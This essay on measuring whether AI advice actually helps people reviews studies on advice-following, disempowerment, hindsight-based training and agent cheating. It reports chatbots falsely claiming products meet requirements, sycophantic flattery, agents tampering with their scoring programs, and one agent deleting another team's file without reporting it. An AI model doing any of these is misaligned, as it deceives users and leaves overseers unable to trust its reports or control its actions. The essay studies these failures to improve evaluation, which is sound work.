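Personal advice is harder to check than a mathematics answer, but researchers can ask people whether they followed it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had asked for personal advice said they had followed it, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time.

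By this measure the advice succeeded, but people who received it ended up no better off than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. Their well-being was slightly lower right after the conversation and about the same at the follow-up. Asking them whether the advice had helped would have made it look more effective. On a five-point scale, people who had followed advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than people who hadn't, and the gap was just as large for tips about hobbies.

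An assistant might also use flattery to get people to follow its advice. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice when the conversation was more flattering, though a broader measure of sycophancy showed no clear link. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly.

These results don't prove that the advice was useless. Luettgau and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, and 20 minutes on a job application could help someone's career without changing their general well-being within three weeks.

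Ratings can also change once people have acted. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to classify conversations with Anthropic's Claude by "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, Claude repeatedly wrote messages for a user to send to a romantic interest, and the user apparently sent them unchanged. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe type, appearing in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

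The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. Some people told Claude "it wasn't me" after sending a message it had written.

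However, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. In the wider set of conversations, most people who had acted on such beliefs continued to believe them. Like retention, a later rating is a useful check only if the user has discovered the problem by then.

Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations, so they can't show that anyone changed their mind about a given conversation. The signs that a user had acted also often included regret, which makes low ratings less surprising. If a user regretted a message and never opened Claude again, their conversation wouldn't appear among the regretful ones.

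### Asking for ratings after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, turned later judgement into a training method. When people rate an answer immediately, they have to guess how things will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. Let U be how well things eventually go for the user. In simplified form:

immediate value = expected U, given what the user believes after the conversation

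hindsight value = expected U, given a picture of the world that the assistant's claims can't alter

An assistant can raise the immediate value by making the user too optimistic, but it can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to a decision that turns out better.

Waiting for real consequences would be slow and might hurt people, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. In one setting, a chatbot answers a shopper's questions about three products, and the shopper decides whether to buy one. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, then simulates whether the purchase meets the shopper's needs and uses the result to judge which of two conversations was better. Training the chatbot on these judgements makes it more likely to give advice that turns out well.

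The researchers scored each shopper's utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. For example, a shopper who pays $1,000 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $800 gets 0.8.

In simulations, training on immediate ratings made shoppers more satisfied, but their utility fell below zero. One chatbot trained this way falsely claimed that two televisions had the resolution the customer needed. The version trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

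The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether their choice met the requirements.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
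| Regret rate, based on returning the item | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings of the chatbots barely differed, although one had left people much worse off. The test used real people, but they shopped for products that met requirements the researchers had given them, and all the training feedback came from simulated customers.

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight can work even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the simulator isn't given the chatbot's claims and so gives the chatbot no reason to distort them. That removes one incentive to mislead, but the simulator could still be wrong about which decisions work out. If it overestimates how often second shops succeed, it will reward an assistant for persuading Ruth, the baker, to open one.

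The outcome in the shopping test depended on a few listed features, such as price and screen resolution. Simulating what happens after an apology to an estranged sister would be much harder, especially with only one side's account of the quarrel. The researchers acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

### Agents that cheat on checkable tasks

An agent can also game outcome measures that don't depend on anyone's feelings. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing the job properly. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

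Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. One agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Other agents tampered with the program that scored them.

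Such cheating can make a test result meaningless, because a model may appear to have solved a difficult problem when it has only exploited a weakness in the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

Flattery and cheating work through different routes. Approval was b + f in the earlier model. If x is the number of points an agent gains by cheating, then

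test score = b + x

Flattery (part of f) changes the user's opinion, so asking the user again won't reliably reveal it. Cheating changes the test or exploits a gap in it, and often leaves evidence in files and command records. A company can inspect those records, lock the tests, or run the finished program on a clean computer, all without relying on the user to notice anything.

The two can still combine. An agent that reports a fake pass may get an immediate thumbs-up, so x can raise approval for a while. But the problem may show up later in return, as with the faulty spreadsheet formula. For coding tasks, return and test scores make a better pair than return and approval because they share fewer errors.

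Companies can also make the grading stricter. Code can pass every test and still be so messy that nobody wants to maintain it. Lu, Pan and colleagues at the coding company Cognition proposed judging a change by whether the project's maintainers would accept it (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). In a later version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the graders use tests the agent hasn't seen and criteria written by the maintainers. The criteria cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's conventions. Cognition kept maintainer acceptance as the standard in *FrontierCode 2.0*, launched in October 2026.

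Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to write code that works only on the tests, and the maintainers' criteria can catch a change that works but would cause trouble later. Applying those criteria requires judgement, however, so code that merely looks tidy may score too well. Experts also have to write the criteria for each task, which is practical for a benchmark but not for millions of private conversations.

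### Advice and companionship, which have no answer key

Personal advice has no answer key, but a company can ask experts to judge it. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies, with 210 participants in all, in which experts compared AI advice with the most popular replies on Reddit. They ranked the AI's advice higher overall, and for effectiveness, warmth and whether they would seek such advice again. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

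Experts have an advantage over users because the advice isn't about them and so can't flatter them. But they may also like a warm manner, and they usually read only one person's account. GPT-4o may have given better advice than GPT-5 or may only have sounded kinder, and a ranking doesn't show which.

Financial outcomes are easier to simulate than friendships. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research that simulated the finances of people who followed AI advice throughout their lives. Most simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. About 40% of the real people who wrote the questions had less than $10,000 in savings. This doesn't show that asking an AI would make them rich, because the simulated users followed the advice every month. But a company could use the same method to compare two versions of an assistant, with no user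 for either to flatter. Only 6% of users raised the subject of keeping money within easy reach, but 83% of answers discussed it, and Ruth needed that kind of reminder before signing her lease.

Companionship is even harder to check, because people come partly to enjoy the conversation. An expert reading a transcript can't tell whether the user will see fewer friends next month. Trials lasting weeks that measure loneliness and contact with other people are the best available check, though they are slow and can miss small effects.

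### Using retention alongside other measures

A company could survey a random sample of users two or three weeks after a conversation. It should choose the sample on the day of the conversation and contact everyone in it, including people who have stopped using the product. Surveying only current users would leave out those who regretted the advice and left.

Luettgau and colleagues got answers from about 95% of their participants at the follow-up. They paid their participants, who had volunteered for research, so a company would probably get a lower response rate, though paying people to respond would help.

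The questions should cover events as well as feelings. Ruth could say whether she signed the lease, whether the shop is covering its costs, and whether she later learned something the assistant should have mentioned. The developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed, so the company should check some answers against records when users agree to share them.

If the company randomly assigns users to two versions, it can compare their regret rates. The number of answers it needs for each version is roughly

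n ≈ 16·p·(1 − p)/d²

where p is the usual rate of regret and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To notice a rise from 10% to 11%, the company would need about 15,000 answers per version. At $5 each, the whole survey would cost about $150,000, which a large AI company could easily afford before a major release. Finding harm to a very small group would take many more answers, or extra sampling of the conversations most likely to cause it.

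Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones. A company could therefore sample those topics more heavily. It could also calculate return rates separately for each type of task, since someone who returns with a tax question probably isn't coming back for sympathy. For example, it could count how many people who discussed a quarrel came back to discuss another one.

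The same change in return would then mean different things for different tasks. If more people come back for coding help and more of their programs pass hidden tests, the new version is probably better. If more people come back to talk about their relationships but as many regret the advice as before, the company should find out why they are coming back before it releases the new version. A fall in return may be a good sign if follow-up answers show that people solved their problems sooner.

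Like retention, these measures will become less reliable once a company uses them to choose versions. An assistant could lower users' regret by teaching them to blame other people when its advice fails. The company should therefore avoid using at least one outcome to train the assistant or choose versions, and preferably have outsiders measure that outcome. If an assistant convinced Ruth that her landlord had ruined the second shop, she might not regret taking its advice, but her bank balance would still show the loss.
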